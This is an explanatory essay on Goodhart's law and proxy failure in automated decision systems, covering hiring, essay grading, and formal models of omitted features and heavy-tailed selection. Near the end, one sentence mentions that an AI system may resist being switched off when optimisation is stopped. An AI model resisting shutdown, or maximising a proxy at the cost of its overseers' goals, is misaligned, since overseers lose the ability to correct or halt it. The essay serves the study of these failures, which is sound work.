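# How automated decision systems narrow evaluation to criteria fixed in advance

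## Proxies, targets and fixed criteria

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or decides cases by a rule set in advance. Employers and lenders use such systems to sort applications, and schools use them to grade essays. The rule's criteria are the features it counts, the weight it gives each one and the outcome it targets, and they stay the same from case to case. Fixed criteria make decisions fast and consistent, but anything they leave out cannot count in a case's favour, however much it matters to the people who use the system. How much harm this does and whether human evaluators do better are open questions in several fields, including monetary economics and machine learning.

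Take an invented employer that fills fifty customer-support jobs a year from a thousand applications. It wants staff who solve callers' problems and stay calm with the angry ones. That is its goal, and nobody has a number for it. What the personnel files do hold, for everyone hired in the past five years, is a typing-test result, years of experience, the number of previous employers, and whether the person was still there after twelve months. An analyst fits a formula to the files:

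score = w₁ × typing + w₂ × experience + w₃ × previous employers

The analyst picks the three weights so that the score predicts who stayed the year as closely as possible. Staying the year is the target variable, the recorded outcome that a system learns to predict. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal. This employer uses staying as a proxy for being good at the job, and the score as a proxy for staying. Patience with angry callers is an omitted feature, because it matters to the goal but the score does not depend on it.

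A system can predict its target variable well and still miss the goal. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, retell a medical case in which researchers looked for entries in patients' records that best predicted a future stroke. Several of the strongest predictors made no medical sense, among them accidental injuries, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy. A stroke appeared in the records only if the patient had gone to a doctor, got the right tests and ended up with a billing code for stroke, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care.

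### Applying, selecting and optimising

People often run together three things that an organisation can do with a score, and they have quite different effects on an omitted feature.

Scoring a single applicant ignores that person's patience but has no other effect on it. Two applicants with identical forms get identical scores, even if one is patient with callers and the other hangs up on them.

An employer that selects the fifty highest scorers from a thousand applicants may get a more or less patient workforce without having decided anything about patience. If patience is unrelated to the score, the fifty will be about as patient as the thousand. If the two are correlated, selecting on the score will also raise or lower average patience. Suppose that both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3. The top 5 per cent of scorers average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean on the score,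 so they will average about 0.6 above it on patience. With a correlation of −0.3, they will average about 0.6 below it.

Optimising means changing the cases, or producing new ones, so that the score goes up. For example, the employer might give its advertising budget to a program that tries thousands of wordings and websites and keeps those that attract applicants with the highest average score. The program might settle on adverts that promise a quiet desk and plenty of typing. Those adverts would put off people who like talking to strangers, and patience among the applicants would fall even though nobody selected against it.

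Patience falls only if what raises the score conflicts with what maintains the omitted feature. This can happen when both draw on the same budget of time or money or, as here, when two sorts of people respond to different adverts. Without such a conflict, patience can stay the same or even rise. A theorem on omitted features gives conditions under which the damage must occur. Even if patience falls, the employer may not be worse off, because staff who stay longer are also valuable. Proxy failure is the narrower case in which raising the proxy further makes the goal itself worse. It becomes a greater concern as optimisation pressure grows, meaning that search, training or selection pushes the proxy harder.

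Thomas and Uminsky report that, as of 2020, at least 22 American states used essay-grading software that relies mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and subject-verb agreement. Such software gives no credit for creativity in an ordinary essay. A school that gave prizes to the top scorers would reward creative writers only to the extent that creativity goes with long words. A much worse failure is that the software gives high scores to gibberish, which computer programs can produce by stringing sophisticated words together at random. These essays have the features that the software counts but no meaning. No teacher would have thought to list meaning as a criterion, because ordinary essays nearly always have some.

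### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the danger comes from central banking. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper. His later first-person account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), explains what went wrong across several countries. Central banks wanted to control inflation and needed an intermediate target that was easier to manage. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a total such as cash plus bank deposits) that had so far moved most steadily with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was especially bad for the aggregate the bank had chosen.

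At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, but he offers reasons why it might hold. People change their behaviour when a new policy gives them an incentive to, which is the core of the Lucas critique in economics. Officials who have set a target also want to be seen to hit it, and may distort their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others.

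Goodhart's original case is less clear-cut than its fame suggests. Each bank had picked the aggregate with the best record, and part of a best record is usually luck, so some decline would have followed even if nobody had tried to control anything. Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships anyway, but he was struck that the chosen aggregates fared worst. That pattern could also have appeared because their earlier records were partly luck.

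Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a similar point about social statistics. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with making it before Goodhart and independently. According to Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in full in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, the more a society uses a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the number will distort the activity it was meant to track. Campbell's example of policing shows both harms. A department under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes can delay recording a complaint until it has solved the case, which makes the reported share misleading. It can also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of old burglaries, some of which he may not have committed,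 which distorts justice itself. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of an essay first published in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) draws on examples from pay and promotion. One is an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. This measure missed most overpayments, because customers complained when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid. Staff could not always tell from the doctor's form which of two operations a patient had had, and writing to ask would have hurt their figures for prompt payment. Even honest staff therefore had reason to overpay, and new recruits in more than one section soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

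Kerr puts part of the blame on managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards. He thinks such standards may work in highly predictable areas of an organisation but are likely to misdirect effort elsewhere. He chose his cases because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often reward systems fail. Boettger and Greer (1994) dispute his diagnosis in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do so. Kerr himself grants that in some of his examples the people in charge may have been getting what they really wanted. So anyone who calls a score incomplete first has to find out what its users want from it, and official statements of purpose are a poor guide to that.

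Two decades later, Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), restated it in the form most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

This version is catchier than the Sydney remark and claims much more. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that much of the meaning was lost when "statistical regularity" became "measure". A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. Similarly, the number of infections is a very good measure of progress in a campaign to eliminate smallpox. In Davies's reading, Goodhart was warning against targeting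 something that merely correlates with what one cares about, and the remedy is to target the thing itself.

That seems right about Goodhart, and it means the Strathern wording is not always true. As advice, it helps only where somebody can measure the goal. The employer in the example chose twelve months' service as its target because it had no count of how many callers were treated well. Davies also accepts that people can game a well-chosen target.

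### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures attributed to Goodhart's law into four variants by mechanism. In their basic model, a regulator cannot observe its goal, G, so it relies on a metric, M, and accepts only cases in which M exceeds a threshold.

- **Regressional.** Choosing cases for a high M also chooses them for whatever error M contains. Let M be G plus random noise, with the noise averaging zero and varying as much as G does. An applicant who scores four points above average will then, on average, be only two points better than average.
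- **Extremal.** Selection reaches cases unlike the ones in which people first observed the link between proxy and goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so the usual relation between the reading and the damage fails in the worst storms.
- **Causal.** Someone intervenes on the proxy, or on a factor that connects it with the goal, and the intervention breaks the connection. A teacher who alters the marks in the register raises M without teaching anybody anything.
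- **Adversarial.** Other people have goals of their own and respond to the proxy. The stock example is a bounty on cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. University of Bonn (2023) researchers describe a similar case in Hanoi as well documented: the French colonial government paid for rat tails, and soon rats without tails were running about the city, presumably left alive to breed, while some residents set up rat farms.

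The regressional effect is the mildest of these and the only one that Manheim and Garrabrant call unavoidable. In the simple model, a higher score still predicts a better applicant, though by less than the score suggests. The employer loses nothing by preferring the higher scorer, so this is not proxy failure in the narrow sense. Under the other mechanisms, optimizing the proxy further can be useless or harmful.

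Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so the employer is exposed to both as soon as it starts taking the top fifty. Causal and adversarial effects require someone to act, and might begin when applicants hear that the typing test counts and stop practising anything else. The variants often occur together, and an observer who sees only that a score has lost its value may not be able to tell which of them caused this. The classification is based on small models and illustrations, many of them hypothetical, so it does not show how common each variant is.

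### New weights, same target

A natural reply is that a learning system does not have fixed criteria at all, since its owners can retrain it whenever new data come in. The reply confuses two things that retraining might change. Thomas and Uminsky take their account of training from a standard textbook: it is the process of finding parameters θ that significantly reduce a cost function J(θ). For the employer's formula the parameters are the three weights, and a simple cost function would be

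J(w) = average over past hires of (stayed − score)²

where "stayed" is 1 for a person who lasted the year and 0 for one who left. A further year of hiring adds rows to the table. If typing has come to matter less, the new minimum of J will lie at a smaller w₁, and the formula will have adapted to the world in a real sense. The column called "stayed" is still the thing that it predicts. Patience gets no more credit than before. In the stroke case, likewise, more records of the same kind would have helped the model to find frequent users of health care.

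Adding a feature may not help. Suppose the employer starts recording a practice call with each applicant and has someone rate the applicant's patience. The formula can then include patience, but only to the extent that it predicts who will stay. If patient people get the worst callers, burn out and leave early, retraining will give patience a negative weight, and applicants will score lower for a quality the employer wanted.

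To change the target, somebody has to replace the outcome column, perhaps with callers' reports of whether their problem went away. This requires a decision about what should count, and adding rows to the old table does not replace that decision. A team can make the decision while retraining the model, but the two are usually separate. The target can also change without a decision. If the personnel office begins to log transfers as departures, "stayed" will no longer include employees who transferred, even though the label is the same.

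Thomas and Uminsky conclude that deep learning is by definition a process in which a measure is the target, and that AI therefore heightens the risks of optimising metrics. The first claim is true of a model's parameters, which training adjusts to optimise the measure. But fitting a formula to past hires changes the formula's weights, not the applicants. Optimisation affects the people or things being scored when somebody selects on the finished score, when applicants adapt to it, or when a second system is trained to raise it. Training a second system this way is common in current machine learning, and that system can search for ways to raise the fixed score far more extensively than any job applicant could.

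### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use formal models to prove that an omitted feature must suffer under stated assumptions, but not to show how often those assumptions hold. In experiments with machine-learning systems, researchers can choose a measurable goal, hide it from the system, and find the point at which raising the proxy begins to hurt the goal. It is unclear whether their results carry over to goals that nobody can measure. Auditors and field researchers study deployed systems that affect real people, but they usually cannot vary one thing at a time.

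The remaining evidence is about people. Experiments on surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as the thing it stands for, test whether human evaluators avoid the problem in the first place. Researchers who follow graders over time can show that standards change, but it is harder to show that a standard changed for a good reason. Comparisons of expert judgment with fixed rules bear most directly on which of the two an organisation should use, but researchers usually score both against a recorded outcome, which is itself a target variable. If that outcome is whether a new hire stayed for a year, an interviewer who is excellent at judging patience would get no credit for that skill.

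## Formal models of what a score leaves out

The invented employer's adverts reduced patience because one advert could not appeal equally to fast typists and to people who enjoy talking to strangers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a general model of this kind of conflict. In the model, a human designer gives a robot an incomplete list of what matters and lets it change the world. The mathematics does not depend on who makes the changes, so it applies equally well to a manager with a spreadsheet.

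In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each feature that matters to the goal. The goal is a function U of all L features and rises whenever any of them rises. The proxy depends on only J of the features, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those. Resources are limited, so a cost function C, which rises with every feature, must not exceed a fixed budget. Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The goal, the proxy and the cost are all continuous, so a tiny change in a feature never makes any of them jump.

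Suppose the employer has forty hours to train each recruit and can divide them between typing practice and practice with difficult callers. The employer has a program draw up the timetable and instructs it to maximise typing speed. Then L is 2 (typing speed and patience), J is 1 (typing speed) and the budget is forty hours. The floor for patience is the level recruits have when they arrive.

### Why omitted features sink to the floor

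Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if maximising the proxy brings the world to some final state, every omitted feature is at its floor in that state. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the proxy has reached its highest affordable value while an omitted feature, say patience, is still above its floor.
2. Lower patience slightly. The proxy does not depend on patience, so it stays where it was.
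3. Cost rises with every feature, so lowering patience has also lowered the cost, and part of the budget is now free.
4. Spend the free part on a feature that the proxy counts. The proxy goes up, so it had not reached its highest value after all.

In the timetable, any hour still devoted to difficult callers is an hour that could go to typing.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. If maintaining patience used no resources, lowering it would free none and the argument would fail. The program must also be able to lower patience, and it must keep going for as long as any gain in the proxy remains, however small. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee complained that the assumptions about everything strictly increasing were "doing a lot of work", and reduced the theorem to the claim that if moving in one direction always makes room for gains in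 other directions, an optimiser will move that way as far as it can. Another referee objected that the model presupposes an AI agent that can take arbitrary actions, whereas engineers build systems for limited tasks and test them.

Both complaints seem fair. A hiring formula that only ranks the people who apply cannot reduce anyone's patience in exchange for a higher score. But an employer that redesigns its adverts, training and managers' targets around the formula is much closer to the situation the model describes.

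An omitted feature at its floor is also not necessarily bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the same model, gives a simple case. Let the budget be x + y ≤ 5, the goal x + 2y and the proxy y, so that x is the omitted feature. Moving one unit from x to y takes 1 from the goal and adds 2, so putting everything into y is best for both the goal and the proxy, even though it leaves x at its floor.

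### A worked example

Neth's main example has two features, x and y, which he suggests reading as happiness and beauty. The goal is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can go below zero, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each additional unit of a feature therefore adds twice as much to the cost as the unit before it. An uneven state has a higher cost than an even one with the same total, so the best state for the goal is an even split. Setting x = y gives 2ˣ = 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and the goal's value is about 6.64.

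Maximising the proxy means making x as large as possible, which requires y = 0. Since 2⁰ = 1, that leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x is about 4.25. The goal's value is then also about 4.25.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the starting point. Suppose the program starts at (3, 3), which costs 16 and is worth 6. Neth makes no assumption about the route from there to the proxy's maximum, so suppose also that the program raises x while budget remains and cuts y only when it has to.

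| x (the proxy) | y | Cost | Goal, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

The goal first rises almost to its maximum, because the program is using up slack. It then falls, and each unit of y given up adds less to x than the one before, with the last adding only 0.08. The proxy, x, rises in every row, so a manager who looked only at x would see uninterrupted progress. Experimenters have since measured curves of this shape in machine-learning systems.

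If the same program starts at (2, 2), where the goal is only 4, it raises x to 4 while leaving y at 2, and the goal rises to 6. If it continues, it follows the same boundary down to the same corner, where the goal is 4.25. Maximising the incomplete proxy all the way still improves the goal slightly, but stopping at (4, 2) would improve it about eight times as much.

Neth distinguishes two losses. The ideal proxy loss is how much worse the corner is than the best possible state, about 2.40 in this example. It is also the most utility anyone should give up to learn the real goal and maximise that instead. The actual proxy loss is how much worse the corner is than the starting point. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2).

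In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the goal for a site that recommends posts is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of the features' squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. When they simulated optimizing the proxy, the goal rose for a while, levelled off and then fell quickly. The same thing happened with every other pair of features, so choosing a different pair would not have prevented the fall. If each feature's minimum is zero and the proxy is the plain sum of its two features, maximizing it leaves those two at about 7.07 each and the others at zero. The goal is then about 14.1, compared with 20 if all four features are equal.

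### When the goal suffers too

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition that guarantees harm for any incomplete proxy. For every level u, the set of states that are within budget and worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact, which here means that it includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction will either exceed the budget or bring the value below u. They prove that the condition holds exactly when, for any incomplete proxy and any level u, maximising the proxy eventually brings the goal's value down to u or lower, provided that an omitted feature's floor is low enough.

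The budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with the goal x + y meets the condition. x stays below 4.33 however much y the program gives up. If the floor for y were −10 instead of 0, the goal would be about −5.7 at the proxy's maximum, and lower floors would reduce it without limit. By contrast, the budget x + y ≤ 5 with the goal x + 2y fails the condition, because exchanging x for y can improve the goal indefinitely.

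The first of Neth's two objections is that the guarantee depends on the variables having low minimum values, which they may not have in practice. The start at (2, 2) meets the compactness condition, yet maximising the proxy leaves the goal higher than before, because y cannot go below zero. In the training example, forty hours of typing practice will do little harm to recruits who are already patient.

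His other objection is that compactness excludes every goal that has a worst possible value. If nothing can be worse than −100, then every affordable state is worth at least −100, including those in which the features fall without limit. The set of affordable states worth at least −100 is therefore unbounded, and the condition fails. Neth shows that this has little to do with proxies by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which squeezes all values into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. The compactness condition now fails, although the best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the proxy still leads to the corner.

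One of his two proposed replacements, *Minimal Balance*, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every feasible state that is best for the goal. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their minimums, so it cannot produce a best state. This conclusion is weak because an organisation can fall short of the best state and still be much better off than it is today.

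*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current state. Maximising the proxy must then lead to a worse state than the current one. In the worked example, no feasible state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4. Minimal Balance holds at both points.

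These conditions also depend much less on numerical values. Actual Balance only requires people to rank states from worse to better, and Minimal Balance only requires them to agree on which states are best. Compactness depends on the numerical scale, as the squeezing trick shows. But a ranking does not measure how much worse an outcome is. On Neth's squeezed scale, the move from (3, 3) to the corner is a drop from 0.998 to 0.986, which someone could dismiss as minor if those numbers measured what was at stake.

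Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem already puts the omitted feature at its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that this minimum is worse than today, so the conclusion follows in one step. The condition is still useful because it replaces an abstract condition with a question people can answer: if this feature were as low as it could go, would the organisation be worse off than now, no matter how high the score? The answer is surely yes for patience at a support centre and surely no for recruits' knowledge of opera. Neth thinks the answer will often be yes, because the world is already somewhat balanced and there is usually some reason for the way things are. That seems plausible for features that somebody currently works to maintain, but less so for a system that was failing before it adopted the score.

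Neth also points out that the theorem applies even to proxies that include none of the goal's features, because the proof never uses the assumption that the goal rises with the features in the proxy. For example, the goal could depend only on x and the proxy only on y, with y chosen because it has correlated with x in the past. If x and y compete for the same budget, maximising y will drive x to its minimum, however strong the past correlation. This is one way to get the collapse that Goodhart described.

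All of these results describe where maximisation ends up in the long run, if it converges. They don't show how fast it gets there, because that depends on the route. In the table above, the goal is back at its starting value once x has made about 80 per cent of its possible gain, but a different cost function or route would give a different figure. Neth responds to Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead by saying that it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails. Still, an employer that takes the top fifty once a year and changes nothing else may never get near the limit.

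### Tasks that compete for one person's effort

The damage can come much sooner when the pressure is on a person who decides how to spend the day. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why so many employees get a fixed wage even when their employer has a decent measure of output. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and to stop teaching pupils to speak and write well, in favour of whatever was on the test.

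In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂. The test measures only basic skills, and with some random error. The school pays a fixed sum plus α for each point on the test. Effort has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂) for the teacher and a value B(t₁, t₂) for the pupils. If the teacher does some of both, the best rate of pay per point is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

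B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. C₁₂ measures how much harder it becomes to put more effort into one task as the teacher works more on the other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes harder as the teacher does more of it. The denominator adjusts for risk, so a teacher who dislikes uncertainty (high r) should get less performance pay when the test is noisy (high σ²).

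To isolate the effect of the unmeasured task, suppose the test measures basic skills perfectly, so that the denominator is 1, and let B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks do not interfere with each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the school should pay the full value, α = 1. If they compete for the teacher's energy, with C₁₂ = 0.5, the best rate drops to 0.5, although the test is just as accurate as before. The more the school pays for test scores, the more pay the teacher gives up by spending time on thinking skills. The school cannot reward the teaching of those skills directly, so it can encourage it only by paying less for test scores.

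If thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, the formula gives a rate of −0.5, so the school should pay for lower scores. Teachers could presumably produce low scores easily, so the sensible rate in practice is zero. If teaching basic skills instead makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative, and when it is −0.5 the best rate rises to 1.5. Whether a school should worry about an omitted task therefore depends on whether that task competes with the measured one or supports it, which even an accurate test does not show.

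Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a building contractor whose courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice can't be measured, while finishing on time is easy to check. They assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so a contractor on a fixed fee will still put in some hours. They also assume that an hour is equally tiring on any task, so the contractor doesn't mind how those hours are divided. Finally, they assume that the job is worthless to the homeowner if the unmeasurable part gets no attention.

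Under these assumptions, the best bonus for finishing on time is zero. With a fixed fee, the contractor willingly divides those hours as the homeowner asks. With any bonus, time spent on punctuality earns extra money but time spent on courtesy does not, so the contractor spends every hour on punctuality. With a penalty for punctuality, the contractor neglects it and works less overall. The result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk.

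Here effort on the omitted task falls to zero as soon as the incentive appears, not only in the long run. This result rests on extreme assumptions. Few contractors would stop being polite altogether for a one-pound bonus. In the milder case the formula covers, a weak incentive is better than none.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a study of American electronics firms, which found that the difficulty of measuring an individual salesperson's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of additional sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. These patterns fit the model, but Holmstrom and Milgrom chose them to illustrate it, and other explanations are possible. They note that homeowners, for example, may leave out completion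 bonuses just because they keep changing the design.

Under the model, an employer could also address the problem without changing the measure, by grouping tasks into jobs so that one person does the measurable work, with strong incentives, and another does the hard-to-measure work, with weak ones. The support centre could have some staff type up cases and others talk to angry callers, and pay only the typists by output.

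### Noisy proxies and heavy tails

Selection can go wrong even if nobody moves any effort or money around. Let M = G + ξ, where M is the score, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. Suppose first that G and ξ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the usual bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone scores m. The goal and the discrepancy have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it:

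expected G, given a score of m = m/2

This is the regressional effect, the mildest of the four variants of Goodhart's law. Stricter selection still gives better results. The top 5 per cent of scorers average about 1.46 standard deviations above the mean on the goal, the top 1 per cent about 1.88, and the top 0.1 per cent about 2.38.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the goal and the discrepancy to be correlated. If the goal has variance a, the discrepancy variance b, and their covariance is c, the expected goal among people who score above a high bar m is roughly

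m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The quantity a + c is the covariance between the goal and the score. So if all the variables follow a bell curve, a score that initially correlates positively with the goal will not turn harmful, however strict the selection. The correlation *within* the selected group does fade towards zero, because people who clear a very high bar have nearly the same score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. An analyst who checked the score only on people already hired might wrongly conclude from the low correlation that it was useless.

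Strict selection can make score and goal negatively correlated among the top scorers when the discrepancy between them has a heavy tail, which means that extreme errors are rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves this for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent discrepancy that follows a power law, where the probability density of an error of size x falls off as x^−β and β is greater than 3.

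The reason is that worse applicants who clear the bar overshoot it by more on average. Suppose the bar is 10 and β is 4. An applicant with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10 to clear it, and an applicant with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9. When a power-law quantity exceeds a large value x, the average excess is proportional to x (x/2 when β is 4). The worst applicants (G = 0) who clear the bar therefore score 10 + 5 = 15 on average, and the best (G = 1) score 10 + 4.5 = 14.5, so a higher score among those who got through is a sign of a worse applicant.

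If the errors follow a bell curve, the average overshoot shrinks as the error needed to clear the bar grows, so better applicants clear it by more and the correlation stays positive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also analyze an intermediate case, an exponential distribution, in which the average overshoot is the same whatever error was needed. Above a certain bar, the score then carries no information about the goal, so stricter selection has no benefit but does no harm.

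In the power-law case, the expected goal rises at first as selection tightens, then drops sharply and finally returns to the average of the whole population. When the bar is extremely high, everyone who clears it does so by luck, so the organisation does no better or worse than if it chose at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot an example in which the expected goal collapses even though the standard deviation of the discrepancy is only 1/256 of the goal's and the overall correlation between score and goal is above 0.9999.

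One rough rule relates how selective an evaluator can safely be to the correlation between score and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the evaluator should take no fewer than about the top 49 per cent. With 0.99, the limit is about 14 per cent. Taking the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. An employer that takes the top 5 per cent would need about 0.999, and no hiring test comes close to that.

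These thresholds come from cases in which the goal has a maximum and the error has a heavy tail, and they don't hold generally. If errors follow a bell curve, even a correlation of 0.3 is enough to make strict selection worthwhile. If the goal and the error both have power-law tails, the result depends on which tail is heavier. In one example where the error has the heavier tail, the reversal appears only when someone selects about one case in four million. When the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1 and the proxy improves as selection gets stricter, because an extremely high score then usually means an extremely good case.

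Outcomes can be much worse if the error in the score depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but have heavier tails where the goal is worse. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. In a related case from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. The gibberish essays are a plausible real analogue. An author who does not have to make sense can use as many long words as they like, so the largest errors in the score occur where the essay has the least meaning.

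El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommendation program. It picks an item, the user asks for more or less of something, and the program adjusts. The user's requests depend partly on a fixed taste and partly on what the program has already shown. The score used to choose among versions of the program underestimates that second influence. Over 100,000 random versions, the score and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, yet the version with the highest score achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this as compelling evidence that the same thing happens in practice, and it should not count as such, because they chose how much the score would underestimate the influence.

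An organisation will find it hard to learn which of these cases it is in, because the discrepancy is the score minus the goal, and nobody has measured the goal. It could compare the scores with a sample of careful assessments, but the answer depends on the most extreme errors, which a modest sample will probably not contain.

### Updating the proxy and stopping early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose several solutions, each of which requires certain knowledge. The simplest to state is to forbid the program from changing any feature the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in the goal, since nothing else has changed. But someone has to be able to hold constant a large set of features that they may never have listed. Holding them constant may also be undesirable. One NeurIPS referee gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. The program would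 have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

Their other approach is to change the proxy as the situation changes. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the amount by which the goal rises, per unit of cost, when the feature rises a little:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

At the state (4, 2) in Neth's example, equal small increases in x and y add the same amount to the goal, but the increase in x uses four times as much of the limited resources (2⁴ to 2², or 16 to 4). This makes y four times as sensitive as x, so the designer should switch the proxy from x to y. The program will then trade x for y, and the goal will rise until the sensitivities are equal at (3.32, 3.32). Someone has to keep checking, because if the new proxy stays in place after that, the program will go past the best state to the opposite corner, (0, 4.25).

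Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly updating the proxy works under certain conditions. The proxy should contain the J most sensitive features and score them exactly as the goal would if the omitted features stayed at their current levels. Near the current state, any increase in the proxy then raises the goal. The program must also not change the world too quickly between checks, and it must be efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted feature only in exchange for a gain in the proxy. Without efficiency, no proxy is safe. A recommendation program could destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the best guarantee available is to switch it off at once. If the proxy contains the most and least sensitive features and all the others are held constant, repeated updating reaches the best possible state.

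Defining sensitivity in terms of the goal creates a problem. The referee who brought up the tree observed that anyone who knew the true utility function could use it as the objective. Neth similarly objects that the method requires someone to measure every feature, at least in principle, and to know how much each contributes to the goal, when people turned to a proxy because they could not do that.

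The criticism is right about the theorem but slightly too harsh on the idea behind it. Choosing which features to include requires only comparing them as things stand now. A manager may well know that the support centre currently needs patience more than typing speed, without having a formula for a good support centre. But the manager cannot write down the exact proxy that the proof requires, so the guarantee does not apply even if the judgement is sound. Using several proxies at once helps somewhat, but as Neth points out, they can all omit a feature that nobody knows how to measure.

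Neth's own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", is to build the best proxy available and maximise it while watching whether things in general are getting better or worse. If they start getting worse, the optimisation stops and begins again once someone has found a better proxy. This requires less information, because an observer only has to know whether things are improving or declining, not how good they are. From (3, 3), an observer who stopped the program at the first sign of decline would end up near 6.58, just short of the best possible 6.64. Other researchers have developed and tested versions of early stopping for machine learning.

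It can be hard to know even whether the goal is rising or falling. The effects of maximising a proxy may appear late, so an employer may hire rude staff for two years before callers complain. A decline may also have another cause, such as a bad product launch that makes every caller angrier, and stopping would then abandon a proxy that was helping. Neth adds that organisations may have legal or institutional reasons to continue, and that an AI system may resist being switched off. The method also does not guarantee any improvement, because the goal may start to fall on the first day.

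When the problem is selection with heavy-tailed errors, stopping early means setting a lower bar. Choosing the right bar requires knowing roughly how heavy the tail is, which the organisation rarely will. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of weakening the incentive requires less knowledge than any of these. The employer has to know that the omitted task exists, matters and competes with the measured one, and that people will do some of it without extra pay, but does not have to measure the task or track whether it is improving. Theassumption that some work will be done without extra pay makes sense for teachers and contractors, but a program that maximises typing speed will not spend time on difficult callers unless doing so raises its typing speed.

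## Controlled experiments with machine-learning systems

An employer that wants to stop a program at the first sign of decline needs a way to detect it. In a laboratory, the experimenter can use a second measure to represent the goal and plot it against the proxy as optimisation pressure grows. However, that measure has to be something a computer can calculate.

### A reward model in place of people

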